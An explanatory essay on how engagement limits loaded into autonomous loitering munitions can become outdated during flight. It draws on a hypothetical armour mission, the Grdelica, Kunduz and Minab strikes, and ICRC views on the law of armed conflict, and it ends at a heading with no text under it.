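# Keeping engagement limits current after an autonomous weapon is launched

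## What are engagement bounds, and how can they be out of date while the weapon is still flying?

Engagement bounds are the limits a military force loads into a weapon before launch. They set where and for how long the weapon may strike, what kinds of target it may attack, which places it must spare, and any conditions that must hold at the moment of a strike. They matter most for weapons that can fly for hours before attacking, especially those that pick their own targets, because the bounds may be the commander's last instructions. Civilians, vehicles and front lines keep moving during the flight, so bounds that were sound at launch can permit a wrongful strike hours later, even if the weapon works exactly as designed.

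### Weapons that wait

A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft with a built-in warhead. It flies to an area, circles until it finds a target or an operator assigns one, and then dives into the target, destroying itself. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, place it between the missile and the drone because it can wait over a battlefield like a drone but can be used only once, like a missile.

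The Harpy, which some analysts call the first of its kind, dates from the 1980s, when Israel wanted a weapon to use against air-defence radars. Crews can move a radar, so an attacker may know that one is in a district without knowing exactly where. A homing missile is poorly suited to this because it has to find its target almost at once. According to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, the American HARM anti-radar missile has about four and a half minutes between launch and detonation, while the Harpy can search for two and a half hours. The same commentary compares anti-radar loitering munitions to airborne mines, except that a mine can stay in place for years and an aircraft runs out of fuel.

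Manufacturers have since built much smaller models for infantry, and the weapons are now common. WiredGov's *Clear Warning* (2026) describes the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, as the first major war between states in which both sides used loitering munitions and drones from the start.

Two Israeli products show the difference between a munition that an operator flies and one that selects targets itself. One is the Harop, which an operator flies. Before launch, its crew uses a ground control station to program a holding area, and the aircraft flies there on its own and circles. An operator then steers it towards a possible target, watches the video, chooses what to hit and orders the attack. IAI's *HAROP* (2025), a brochure from the manufacturer Israel Aerospace Industries, advertises this as human-in-the-loop control and adds that the operator can abort.

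The crew of a Harpy also programs an area, but adds a set of radar frequencies. The aircraft listens for a signal in those bands and, if it finds one, can home in on the source and destroy it without an operator's direct supervision. The people who launch it have decided to attack any enemy radar within a region and a period, but which radar it attacks, and when, depends on what is transmitting as the aircraft passes. IAI's *HARPY* (2025) accordingly uses the words "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget", which do not appear in the Harop brochure.

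That makes the Harpy the usual example of an autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, applies the term to any weapon that selects and strikes targets without human intervention once a person has activated it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC counts mines and "certain 'loitering' munitions" among the existing weapons that fit this definition. It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already chosen.

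Governments have not yet agreed on a legal definition of an autonomous weapon. A United Nations expert group has been negotiating one, and its December 2025 text covers systems that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator intervening at any of those stages. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) uses that text for its scenarios. In August the ICRC (2026) urged states not to weaken or narrow the wording in the group's draft report. The two definitions differ little for present purposes, because a Harpy hunting radars on its own meets both and a Harop under an operator's control meets neither.

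Real weapons are harder to classify than this pair suggests. In the early 2000s, the Harpy gained an optional data link that lets an operator designate targets. The newer Mini Harpy can attack transmitting radars by itself, or an operator can guide it by camera against targets that transmit nothing. Autonomy therefore often depends on the mode in which a weapon is used rather than on its model, and outsiders seldom know which mode an army has used. Watts and Bode (2023) compiled public information on 24 types of loitering munition in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, but much of it came from sales material, and they call the results indicative only.

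### How long they stay up

A weapon's endurance limits how much time there is for circumstances to change between launch and strike, and it ranges from minutes to hours. *Loitering Munitions*, a 2017 survey by the Center for the Study of the Drone, lists the American Switchblade at 0.2 hours. The defence publication Janes reports two hours for the Mini Harpy, and Palladyne AI, which markets the Harpy, advertises missions of up to nine hours.

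| Type | Endurance | Who selects the target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade | 12 to 15 minutes | An operator, by video | Center for the Study of the Drone; Brookings |
| Mini Harpy | 2 hours | The weapon or an operator, depending on mode | Janes; Watts and Bode |
| Chien Hsiang (Taiwan) | 5 hours | Possibly the weapon | Watts and Bode |
| Harop | 9 hours | An operator, by video | IAI |
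| Harpy | Up to 9 hours | The weapon | Watts and Bode; Palladyne AI |

These endurance figures are mostly manufacturers' claims, and they have increased over time. The 2017 survey lists two hours for the original Harpy and nine for a newer version, the Harpy NG. It lists six hours for the Harop, but the 2025 brochure lists nine. Part of the increase is probably due to a newer model being sold under an old name. Still, a planner who relied on the older figures could badly underestimate how long a weapon now in service can remain dangerous.

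### What goes into the bounds, and who puts it there

No public standard lists what every set of bounds must contain. Six kinds cover most of what a commander would want to fix in advance:

- Area: a box, circle or corridor on the map, outside which the weapon may not strike.
- Time: the earliest and latest moment for a strike. An empty fuel tank ends the mission anyway, but a commander can choose to stop sooner.
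- Target profile: the sensor pattern that triggers a strike. For a Harpy this is a range of radar frequencies. For an anti-tank weapon it might be a shape or a heat signature, perhaps combined with speed and direction of travel.
- No-strike list: the register of protected places, such as hospitals and schools, that the weapon must not attack.
- Limit on expected civilian harm: the most harm to civilians that the commander will accept from a strike.
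- Conditions for striking: anything else that must be true at the moment of attack. A Harpy can break off and resume circling if the radar it is chasing goes silent, so a continuing signal is one such condition.

The limit on civilian harm differs from the others because a munition can't measure it directly. The munition can compare its position with the edge of a geographic box, or a signal with a list of frequencies, but it has no instrument that measures how many people are indoors. Planners would normally have to turn this limit into something the machine can check, such as a minimum distance from houses or a cap on the number of strikes, based on what they believe about the neighbourhood at the time. A no-strike list can go out of date in a similar way. The weapon can avoid the coordinates of a hospital, but if the staff have moved the patients to a school down the road, someone has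 to add the school to the list.

All of these bounds serve three rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, including checking that targets are military and cancelling an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

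Several people write the bounds, at different times. Bode and Watts describe some human control as coming from the weapon's design, including the programming of its target profiles, and some from operational limits on where, when and for how long a force uses it. Under this scheme, engineers and intelligence specialists would have prepared the profile long before anyone planned the mission. The commander's staff, ideally with a lawyer present, would choose the area and hours and settle the other limits. The crew at the ground control station would then load the completed bounds. Outsiders can't easily tell how closely any particular army follows this pattern, because armies rarely publish their rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force.

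Because different people write the bounds, one munition can easily carry a target profile from last year, a no-strike list from last week and a patrol area from this morning, so its bounds have no single age.

### Three clocks

Three different lengths of time tend to hide behind the phrase "out of date".

Information age is the time since anyone last observed the facts the bounds are based on. If those facts come from several sources, each has its own age, and one old observation may matter a great deal even when the others are recent. The ICRC holds that information for an attack must be timely and up to date, and that attackers must keep gathering it until launch and, as far as feasible, afterwards. Of the three measures, information age bears most directly on whether a strike would be lawful, because it tracks how long conditions on the ground could have been changing unobserved.

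The time since the bounds were written is counted from when a human last decided on them as a set. A commander can use it to tell how old that judgment is, but not how old the evidence behind it was at the time.

Time since launch is the easiest measure of how old the limits are, because the weapon can time its own flight. It also always gives the lowest age, since it leaves out the hours staff need to study imagery and agree on limits, and the time crews then need to load and launch.

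An invented example shows the gaps. A commander expects enemy armour to move through a 10 by 10 kilometre box of open country and villages. A reconnaissance aircraft photographs the box at 22:00, and the pictures show no civilian traffic. The staff write the bounds at 04:00. The munitions may strike only inside the box and only vehicles that match a profile for armour, and they must spare the places on the no-strike list. At 06:00 a crew launches twelve autonomous anti-armour loitering munitions with identical bounds and enough fuel to fly until noon. For simplicity, the crew activates them at launch. A convoy of civilians fleeing a nearby town enters the box at 07:30. From 08:00, jamming blocks all messages between the operator and the munitions.

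| Time | Event | Information age | Since bounds were written | Since launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | Aircraft photographs the box | 0 h | – | – |
| 04:00 | Staff write the bounds | 6 h | 0 h | – |
| 06:00 | Crew launches twelve munitions | 8 h | 2 h | 0 h |
| 07:30 | Civilian convoy enters the box | 9.5 h | 3.5 h | 1.5 h |
| 08:00 | Link fails | 10 h | 4 h | 2 h |
| 12:00 | Fuel runs out | 14 h | 8 h | 6 h |

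The numbers are modest by the standards of existing weapons. Six hours of fuel is more than the Chien Hsiang carries and less than IAI claims for the Harop, and a single Chien Hsiang trailer holds up to twelve aircraft. But the setting is harsher than usual. The ICRC says armed forces today typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and often with a human supervising. It also sees these constraints loosening, and is worried about trends including offensive loitering munitions.

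At 08:00 the three clocks read 10, 4 and 2 hours. The 10-hour information age is the sum of three delays: six hours from photograph to bounds, two from bounds to launch and two in flight. An officer who is told only that the munitions have been flying for two hours may think the information is recent, but eight of the ten hours passed before launch. A shorter-lived weapon would not have helped much. A Switchblade launched at 06:00 on the same bounds would be down by about 06:15, but it would still be searching for targets using evidence more than eight hours old.

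The bounds don't account for the convoy because nobody had seen it when the staff wrote them. Its vehicles can be in danger even if they don't look like tanks, because a munition may correctly recognise a real tank and dive on it just as a bus draws alongside.

The clocks are easiest to misread when one resets without the others. If the staff had reviewed the bounds at 05:30 against the same photographs and approved them again, the time since writing would have dropped to zero, but the information would still have been seven and a half hours old. A second reconnaissance flight at 05:30 would have supplied fresh facts, but the bounds would still have reflected the old ones until somebody studied the new pictures and made any necessary changes. If the crew launches twelve replacements at noon with the bounds from 04:00, each takes off with its flight timer at zero and information that is fourteen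 hours old.

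## What changes on the ground after launch, and which bounds does it break?

Old information does no harm if nothing relevant has changed since it was collected. A map of a mountain stays accurate for centuries, while a count of the cars on a road can be wrong within a minute. To judge whether munitions can safely operate on ten-hour-old information, a commander has to ask what the information describes and what could have changed since.

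The table lists the changes most likely to matter while a munition is in flight. Here, a wrongful strike is one the commander would have forbidden had they known the full situation at the moment of impact. Most such strikes are also unlawful, but the term also covers hitting friendly troops and breaking a ceasefire. An outdated bound can also forbid a lawful strike, usually when the same kind of change happens in reverse.

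| What changes | Bound that fails | Effect of the stale bound | If the change runs in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians flee into the area, return to it or commute through it | Limit on expected civilian harm | Permits a wrongful strike | Civilians leave: may forbid a lawful strike |
| An object goes from military to civilian use | Target profile or no-strike list | Permits a wrongful strike | Troops occupy a listed building: may forbid a lawful strike |
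| A fighter surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight | Target profile | Permits a wrongful strike | The fighter resumes fighting: no failure, because the profile still matches |
| A target moves beside a protected place | No-strike list, limit on expected civilian harm | Permits a wrongful strike if the place has no safety distance around it | The target drives back into the open: no failure if the weapon measures the distance itself |
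| Friendly forces advance into the area | Area | Permits a wrongful strike | Friendly forces withdraw: forbids lawful strikes on the ground they left |
| A ceasefire begins or a new order narrows the mission | Time, or the whole set | Permits a wrongful strike | A new order widens the mission: forbids strikes that are now lawful and wanted |
| The target's military value falls | Limit on expected civilian harm | Permits a wrongful strike | The value rises: may forbid a lawful strike |

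The two kinds of failure aren't equally serious, because a strike on a bus can't be undone. Forces can often attack a missed tank later, although soldiers may die in the meantime.

### Civilians and fighters

In the armour mission described earlier, twelve munitions search for targets until noon, based on photographs taken at 22:00. If the staff had limited civilian harm by banning strikes within 200 metres of a house, the rule would protect people at home but not the convoy that enters the box at 07:30 on an open road. If the villagers left, the rule would still ban strikes near their empty houses, and enemy tanks parked among them would be safe until noon.

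Because people commute, the newest photographs aren't always the best guide to who will be on the roads. The 22:00 photographs accurately show empty roads, because people have gone home for the night. By 07:00 the same roads may carry farm workers and children on their way to school. A photograph from 07:00 the day before would be fifteen hours older but still a better guide to the morning. Displacement is harder to plan for because the fighting causes it at unpredictable times.

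People's own status can change even faster. Attackers may not target a fighter who is surrendering or whose wounds have put him out of the fight. The ICRC considers compliance especially difficult in attacks on people, because their protection can change rapidly before a strike. The munitions in the example look for vehicles, but the problem extends to the crews inside. If a tank crew stops, climbs out and raises its hands, the hull stays hot and keeps its shape, so the tank still matches the target profile. The empty tank may remain a lawful target, but the crew is not. The crew can surrender in ten seconds, so an expiry time measured in hours would not help.

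A Harpy can break off its attack if a radar crew gives up and switches off the set, but only because the signal disappears. If the crew surrenders and leaves the set running, nothing triggers the munition to stop.

A target can also endanger a place that the staff did list by moving close to it. Suppose a tank parks 20 metres from a clinic. If the no-strike list holds only the clinic's coordinates, a munition will not aim at the clinic, but it may hit the tank and blow in the windows of the ward. A safety distance around each entry solves this, though only for places on the list. It may also block a justified strike, because a tank beside a clinic isn't automatically immune, and a commander who could see it might find that a small warhead would cause little civilian harm.

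### Why a tank's status is steadier than a truck's

An object is a military objective only if it passes two tests. It must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Both tests appear in the *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, which a committee wrote in 2000 to advise the prosecutor of the United Nations war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign.

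A tank passes the first test by nature, because it was built to fight and remains a fighting vehicle whether it is moving, parked or under repair. A requisitioned truck passes only by use. Suppose an army takes a truck from a haulage firm at 02:00 to carry shells, unloads it at 07:00 and returns it at 08:00, and the owner then fills it with flour. The truck was a military objective at 07:00 and is a civilian vehicle by 09:00, but it has the same shape, the same engine heat and perhaps the same driver, so a target profile that matched it before will still match it.

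The ICRC regards generalised target profiles as a poor fit for objects that are military only by purpose or use, because the status of such objects depends on subtle cues from context. The status of buildings can also change, though more slowly. A school that troops turn into a barracks may become a lawful target while it is still on the no-strike list, and it regains its protection when the troops leave.

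A tank's status is steadier but not permanent. The second test depends on circumstances, so a burnt-out hull may no longer be of value to either side. Even so, a planner at 04:00 can be fairly confident that a tank, unlike the truck, will still be a military object at noon.

A crude profile can mislead people too, as it did in the attack on a refugee convoy near Djakovica in Kosovo on 14 April 1999. According to the ICTY committee, a NATO pilot saw burning villages and then three uniformly shaped, dark green vehicles near a freshly burning house, and concluded that they were carrying the forces responsible for the fires. He dropped the first bomb at about 11:10, and other aircraft joined the attack. By about 12:40 someone had raised doubts, because Serb forces didn't usually travel in convoys of that size, and NATO suspended the attacks at around 13:00. Some 70 to 75 civilians were killed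 and about 100 were injured. NATO later explained that the vehicles' size, shape, colour, spacing and speed had looked military from the air, although the vehicles looked like tractors on the cockpit video.

The convoy may have contained both military and civilian vehicles, which would also raise a second problem. Whether a target is military is a separate question from whether striking it would harm too many civilians. A radar is still a military target after a market opens beside it, but a strike could now harm many more civilians. Restricting a munition to objects that are military by nature addresses only the first question, so it would protect the flour truck but not the bus beside the tank.

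An officer told Human Rights Watch, in a passage that the ICTY committee reproduced, that NATO's air commander changed the rules to forbid attacks on military vehicles mingled with civilian ones. This added a condition for striking, though it's unclear when he made the change. A pilot could apply such a rule by looking out of the window, but a munition would need a way to recognise civilian vehicles and a message that makes it check for them.

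### Friendly troops, ceasefires and falling value

The area bound can become wrong when front lines move. Suppose a friendly company enters the box at 10:00, two hours ahead of schedule. The staff assumed that only the enemy would have armour there when they drew the box, and the target profile offers little protection if both armies drive the same model of tank or the company has captured enemy tanks. No commander would want this strike, even though the rules on distinction and proportionality don't protect an attacker's own troops.

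A ceasefire makes every strike wrongful at once, whatever the target. The time bound ought to prevent strikes after the ceasefire, but the staff set it at noon before anybody knew that the shooting would stop at 09:00, so it expires three hours too late. A new order from headquarters can also make some strikes wrongful, by closing the box or withdrawing permission to hit one kind of vehicle.

Headquarters may not know about the convoy without another reconnaissance flight, but it does know about these changes. For example, it knows when a ceasefire starts because it receives the order. The remaining difficulty is getting that information to twelve aircraft.

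The least visible change is a fall in the target's military value. A limit on civilian harm depends on the military advantage expected from the attack. The staff might accept some risk to nearby farmhouses because the tanks are about to assault a town. By 10:00 the assault has failed and the surviving tanks are retreating, short of fuel. A commander who saw this might require strikes to be at least 500 metres from any house instead of 200, or call off the attack. The tanks and farmhouses look the same as before, so a better sensor would not reveal the problem.

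The munitions can cause the change themselves. All twelve carry identical bounds, which the staff wrote for an intact tank column. If the first four destroy the leading tanks and block the road, the other eight are searching for targets that matter less than the staff assumed. A burning wreck might also keep enough of its shape and heat to match the profile, so a later munition could dive on it while medics treat the wounded beside it.

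### Grdelica bridge, 1999

Official inquiries into three strikes give some evidence of how such failures happen. People chose the target in each strike, and the weapons were a guided bomb, a gunship and cruise missiles, not autonomous loitering munitions. The cases can therefore show how circumstances change or information fails to arrive, but not how often a munition searching on its own would make the same mistakes, or whether it would do better than a crew.

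The earliest case is the clearest example of a target that stays the same while its surroundings change. On 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in eastern Serbia. NATO said the bridge was part of a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo, and the ICTY committee accepted it as a legitimate target. A five-carriage passenger train from Belgrade was crossing at about 11:40, and the first bomb cut one carriage in half. The committee reported at least ten dead and 15 injured, while Human Rights Watch's *Civilian Deaths in NATO Air Campaign* (2000) reported 20 civilians killed.

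General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, said the pilot was watching a five-inch screen and saw the train less than a second before impact, too late to divert the bomb. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who analysed the cockpit video, disputed this. He argued that NATO's footage made events look faster than they were and that the crew had much longer to react. He believed they had aimed at the train. The committee found that even on Wenz's figures, the person guiding the bomb probably had less than seven or eight seconds. It also noted that the crosshairs stayed on the bridge and that the train came into view only after the bomb was released.

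The limit on time since launch failed within seconds. The age of the information was close to zero because the person guiding the bomb had a live picture, but the picture came too late for him to steer the bomb away.

The second bomb is harder to excuse, because this time the controller knew there were passengers on the bridge. The bridge was still standing, so the aircraft circled back and he aimed at the end opposite the one the train had come from. But the wrecked train had slid forward, and smoke and cloud hid the target, so the second bomb hit the train as well. His information about where the passengers were was already wrong, though it was probably only minutes old.

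Clark called the bridge relatively long, but Wenz's study put its length at 50 metres, an estimate the committee repeated. If that estimate is right, neither end of the bridge was safe to aim at. The committee's members disagreed about whether the second attack involved recklessness, but agreed that the incident did not warrant a criminal investigation. They worked entirely from documents and did not visit Yugoslavia.

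The second pass offers limited but worrying evidence about autonomous weapons. According to Clark, the pilot attacked again because he believed he still had to accomplish his mission to destroy the bridge. The controller had an opportunity to reconsider, but a munition ordered to keep attacking until the bridge fell would carry on unless its bounds included an explicit condition about trains.

### Kunduz hospital, 2015

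On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a trauma hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), or Doctors Without Borders. General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan at the time, confirmed in *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (Campbell, 2015) that the aircraft left early without the no-strike data and then lost the data link that would have supplied it. A familiar account of the attack gives these two points, but his statement shows that it leaves out a good deal.

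| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September | MSF sends the hospital's coordinates to American and NATO commands |
| 2–3 October, night | The gunship takes off 69 minutes early, without the no-strike data |
| In flight | The satellite data system fails |
| 3 October, 02:07 | The crew radios the coordinates of its target, which are the hospital's |
| 02:08 | The gunship opens fire |
| 02:19 or 02:20 | MSF calls to say that its hospital is under attack |
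| 02:37 | Headquarters and the ground commander understand the mistake |
| About 02:37 | Firing has stopped |

The aircraft left early because troops were reported under fire elsewhere. Controllers then diverted it to Kunduz, where American special forces were supporting an Afghan unit. The crew had a radio frequency, a call sign and approximate coordinates. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette*, a set of training slides, describes this as not unusual, because the rest would normally follow electronically during the flight. The force was in effect relying on the data link to finish setting the aircraft's bounds after take-off.

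The Washington Times (2016) reports that a commander on the ground emailed the no-strike list, including the hospital's location, but the satellite failure kept it from the crew. An operations officer remembered seeing a piece of paper with the hospital's coordinates at least two days before the strike, but nobody had put the list, which investigators described as "available but not considered," into the plan that staff loaded onto the aircraft's computers.

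Even without a list, the crew had other chances to avoid the mistake. A suspected missile attack had forced the aircraft about eight miles away, and at that distance its sensors placed the correct target coordinates in an open field. The crew looked for the nearest large building and found the hospital. When the aircraft came closer, the system pointed to the right building, but the crew trusted the physical description instead. According to the training slides, the crew also watched the hospital for over an hour and saw nobody who appeared to be armed.

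Voice radio was still working, too. One minute before firing, the crew told headquarters at Bagram that it was about to attack and gave the hospital's coordinates. Officers there had access to the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry on it. Campbell therefore names human error as the main cause. He lists the loss of electronic communications and the lack of a single system for checking proposed targets against the list as contributing factors.

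The investigation found that at least 30 people died and 37 were injured. CENTCOM, the American military command for the Middle East and parts of Asia, notes in its *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* that MSF later raised the death toll to 42, a figure American officials had not independently verified. It also confirms that the hospital was correctly entered in the no-strike database throughout.

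The hospital's coordinates at Kunduz were four days old but still correct, since hospitals seldom move, so the age of the information was not the problem. The clock that comes closest to explaining the strike is the time since the bounds were written, because the crew flew with a plan that left out something headquarters already knew. But a timer would have given no warning, because a new plan with the same omission would have been just as dangerous.

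The case offers evidence both for and against autonomous weapons. A computer can easily compare a target's coordinates with a list, and the coordinates the crew transmitted would have produced a match. A munition with the list on board and an accurate position might therefore have spared the hospital. Without the list, it would have had no such safeguard and no way to check with Bagram. The firing also continued for about 17 minutes after MSF's call, even though this crew could stop as soon as somebody told it to.

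### Minab school, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) attributes the attack to two American Tomahawk cruise missiles and reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that independent investigators counted 157 deaths and the local prosecutor counted 156. Other Iranian figures are higher. By late September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility, although its military investigators had privately thought since March that American forces were probably responsible.

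There is substantial evidence that the school in Minab was targeted because of outdated data, but investigators have not publicly established this as the cause, and there is a second account of why it was targeted.

The evidence that the target data was old comes mainly from unnamed officials who described the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry to the Los Angeles Times. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the American target database still listed the site as military. Satellite images show that walls and entrances separated the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. One intelligence analyst reportedly noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

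Those officials said other errors had added to the database problem, including a rushed schedule in which American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff used Palantir's targeting software, Maven Smart System, to do in minutes what had once taken hours, and some expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had also cut the regional command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. It's unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

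The other account comes from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran. According to the Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that the United States relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and failed to verify it properly. The mission found no evidence that the school was used for military purposes. It also criticised the failure to update targeting information, and judged that the United States had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

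Both accounts could be true. Planners may have believed a report about a commander more readily because the database already called the place a military compound. But the remedy depends on which information led to the strike. If it was the old database entry, someone needed to check the age of the evidence. If it was the report about the commander, the information may have been recent but false, and no limit on information age would have stopped the attack.

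The Pentagon has not settled the matter. In July, *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik relaying CNN, said the final phase of the inquiry had not begun. That is hard to reconcile with the officials who called the inquiry all but complete in September. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited sources who expected no release before the American elections, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian regional report that draws on The Atlantic, said the causes had still not been named.

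Even the timing of the strike is uncertain. A photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* cites a munitions specialist who thought the school and the neighbouring compound were hit simultaneously or nearly so. The difference matters because 40 minutes might have been long enough to learn of the first explosion and call off the second strike.

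If the old database entry did lead to the strike, the problem was the age of the information. The site had changed at least eight years before the attack, but staff finalised the target list in the last days of February, so the approval was only days old. A shorter interval between approval and launch would have made no difference. A recent photograph of the site might have prevented the strike if someone had looked at it.

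## What does the law require of a commander after launch?

Every strike by an autonomous munition must comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, but the commander who sends it out can't check the facts of a particular strike beforehand because he has no address for the target. The planners of the Minab strike had one, so they could have checked what stood there.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains most of those rules. The United States never joined it, but most of its rules on attacks are also customary law, which binds states outside the treaty. Lawyers on both sides of the debate accept that the rules cover autonomous weapons. They disagree about how much a commander has to foresee at launch, and about what he owes civilians afterwards if he can't see or reach the weapon.

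### When the attack begins

The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence. When a soldier fires a rifle, the decision and the violence are about a second apart, so nobody has to ask exactly when the attack started. In the armour mission, the crew activates the munitions at 06:00, and one might dive on a tank at 10:00. The definition doesn't settle whether those four hours are part of the attack or preparation for it.

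In a position paper first issued in October 2025, the ICRC treats each occasion on which an autonomous weapon selects and engages a target as an attack that begins at activation. Its main reason is that the law requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful, and after activation no person takes part in choosing the target. If the attack began only when the munition selected a tank, the judgment would be required when nobody was there to make it. The ICRC also draws on a 1996 treaty on mines, under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment soldiers lay the mine. It acknowledges that other lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, both for autonomous weapons and in general.

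If an attack begins when the weapon is activated, the duty to call off an unlawful attack applies throughout the search, not just in the last seconds of a dive. But this start time could also help a careless commander. Proportionality depends on the harm an attacker expects, not the harm that follows, so a commander who activates the weapon at 06:00 can defend himself by citing what he expected then. The ICRC addresses this by requiring him to anticipate a good deal at activation.

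Activation and launch needn't coincide. Suppose the crew in the armour mission had kept control of the munitions during the flight out and activated them only at 07:00, after checking the box one last time. In the ICRC's view, the attack would begin at 07:00, and the commander would have to consider everything his staff had learned by then.

### Every possible strike

The rest of the ICRC's argument starts from the fact that the commander doesn't know which object will trigger a strike, or where, or when. He therefore has to assess every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and for as long as it is active. He must also account for all relevant and reasonably foreseeable changes in circumstances during that time. Nobody can think through an unlimited number of combinations of strikes and circumstances, so the assessment is possible only if he strictly limits what the weapon may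 attack, and where and for how long it operates.

That final step makes engagement limits a legal matter as well as a tactical one, because a commander who sets them too loosely can't carry out the assessment he is required to make.

The ICRC concludes that, to comply with the rule of distinction, users should restrict autonomous weapons to targets whose legal status will probably stay the same between activation and strike. This is the legal reason for preferring the tank to the requisitioned truck. In another ICRC example, a weapon targets a type of troop carrier. Activating it would be an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it, or did not know what else might trigger it. Because the activation itself is unlawful, the user would presumably have no defence even if the weapon hit no civilian vehicles.

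A commander who sends several munitions at once may want to judge proportionality by weighing the harm from one strike against the benefit of all of them. The ICRC allows this only where the strikes are part of one attack, which must be a finite event with defined limits. For example, a force that sends loitering munitions against radars as part of an attack on an air-defence system may judge each strike's military advantage in the light of the whole attack. A commander who sends twelve munitions against one tank column that is about to assault a town could fairly claim to do the same. His claim would be much weaker if he sent them to hunt any tank in 100 square kilometres, and he would have to justify each strike by its own advantage.

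The words "reasonably foreseeable" limit the ICRC's duty to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" are lawful to what a competent commander should have expected. Without that limit, the duty would rule out every weapon, since any munition can malfunction and civilians may be on any road. The ICRC is therefore closer to its critics than the phrase "any and all possible strikes" suggests.

The ICRC also wants a treaty with firmer limits. The treaty would confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature and ban those that target people. It would limit the duration, area and number of strikes, and forbid use where civilians or civilian objects are present. A person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time, to the maximum extent feasible. Where that isn't feasible, the weapon would need an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself. The ICRC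 derives these proposals from existing law but concedes that states disagree about what that law requires. A commander who sends munitions over inhabited country would break the proposed treaty, but whether that breaks current law depends on the circumstances.

### The duty to cancel or suspend

Article 57(2)(b) of the Protocol requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't a military objective or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The ICRC describes this as a duty to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack, citing both the article and the matching rule of customary law. It defines "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time.

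These words are easier to apply to a pilot who sees a bus pull onto the bridge than to an autonomous munition, because something has to become apparent to a person and there may be nobody watching. On a narrow reading, the duty would never arise for a commander who had stopped looking, so he would be legally safer than one who had kept a reconnaissance aircraft over the box. The ICRC avoids this result by pointing to a separate duty to gather information, which continues during the attack as far as feasible. A commander who could have kept watch therefore can't rely on his own ignorance. It is less clear whether he can if the only aircraft was needed elsewhere.

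It's also uncertain whose knowledge counts. At Kunduz, whoever took MSF's call had good reason to believe the target was a hospital long before anyone who could stop the firing understood this. With an autonomous munition, the person who learns of the convoy may be a village policeman or an allied drone operator with no idea whom to call.

If the commander knows about the convoy but can't get a message through, no rule can sensibly require him to stop the strike at 08:10. The ICRC instead considers his earlier choice of weapon. It argues that using an autonomous weapon can't in itself excuse a failure to take precautions, including those that would have been feasible with a different weapon. If a remotely operated munition was available and would have let someone stop the strike, the law may have required him to use it.

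For the same reason, the ICRC denies that instructions issued before an attack are sufficient precautions on their own. If they were, there would be little reason for the duty to cancel to continue during the attack. The ICRC takes the same view of technical features such as a self-deactivation mechanism or a sensor-based fuse. In the armour mission, a timer set for noon would stop the munitions at noon whatever happened at 07:30. A feature that shut a munition down when it detected a bus would offer more protection, but only if the bus looked as the designers had expected.

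The ICRC sees some value in these features, since a commander choosing between two autonomous weapons may have to take the one he can deactivate quickly. It would also permit some weapons that nobody can deactivate after launch, under tight limits and with a means of self-destruction. This leaves a gap in its account. If advance instructions never suffice alone and nobody can intervene later, something else has to make the attack lawful. The only candidate is a setting so confined that nobody expects to need to cancel the attack. The ICRC doesn't say how confined the setting must be, in hours or kilometres.

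### The case for judging the commander at launch

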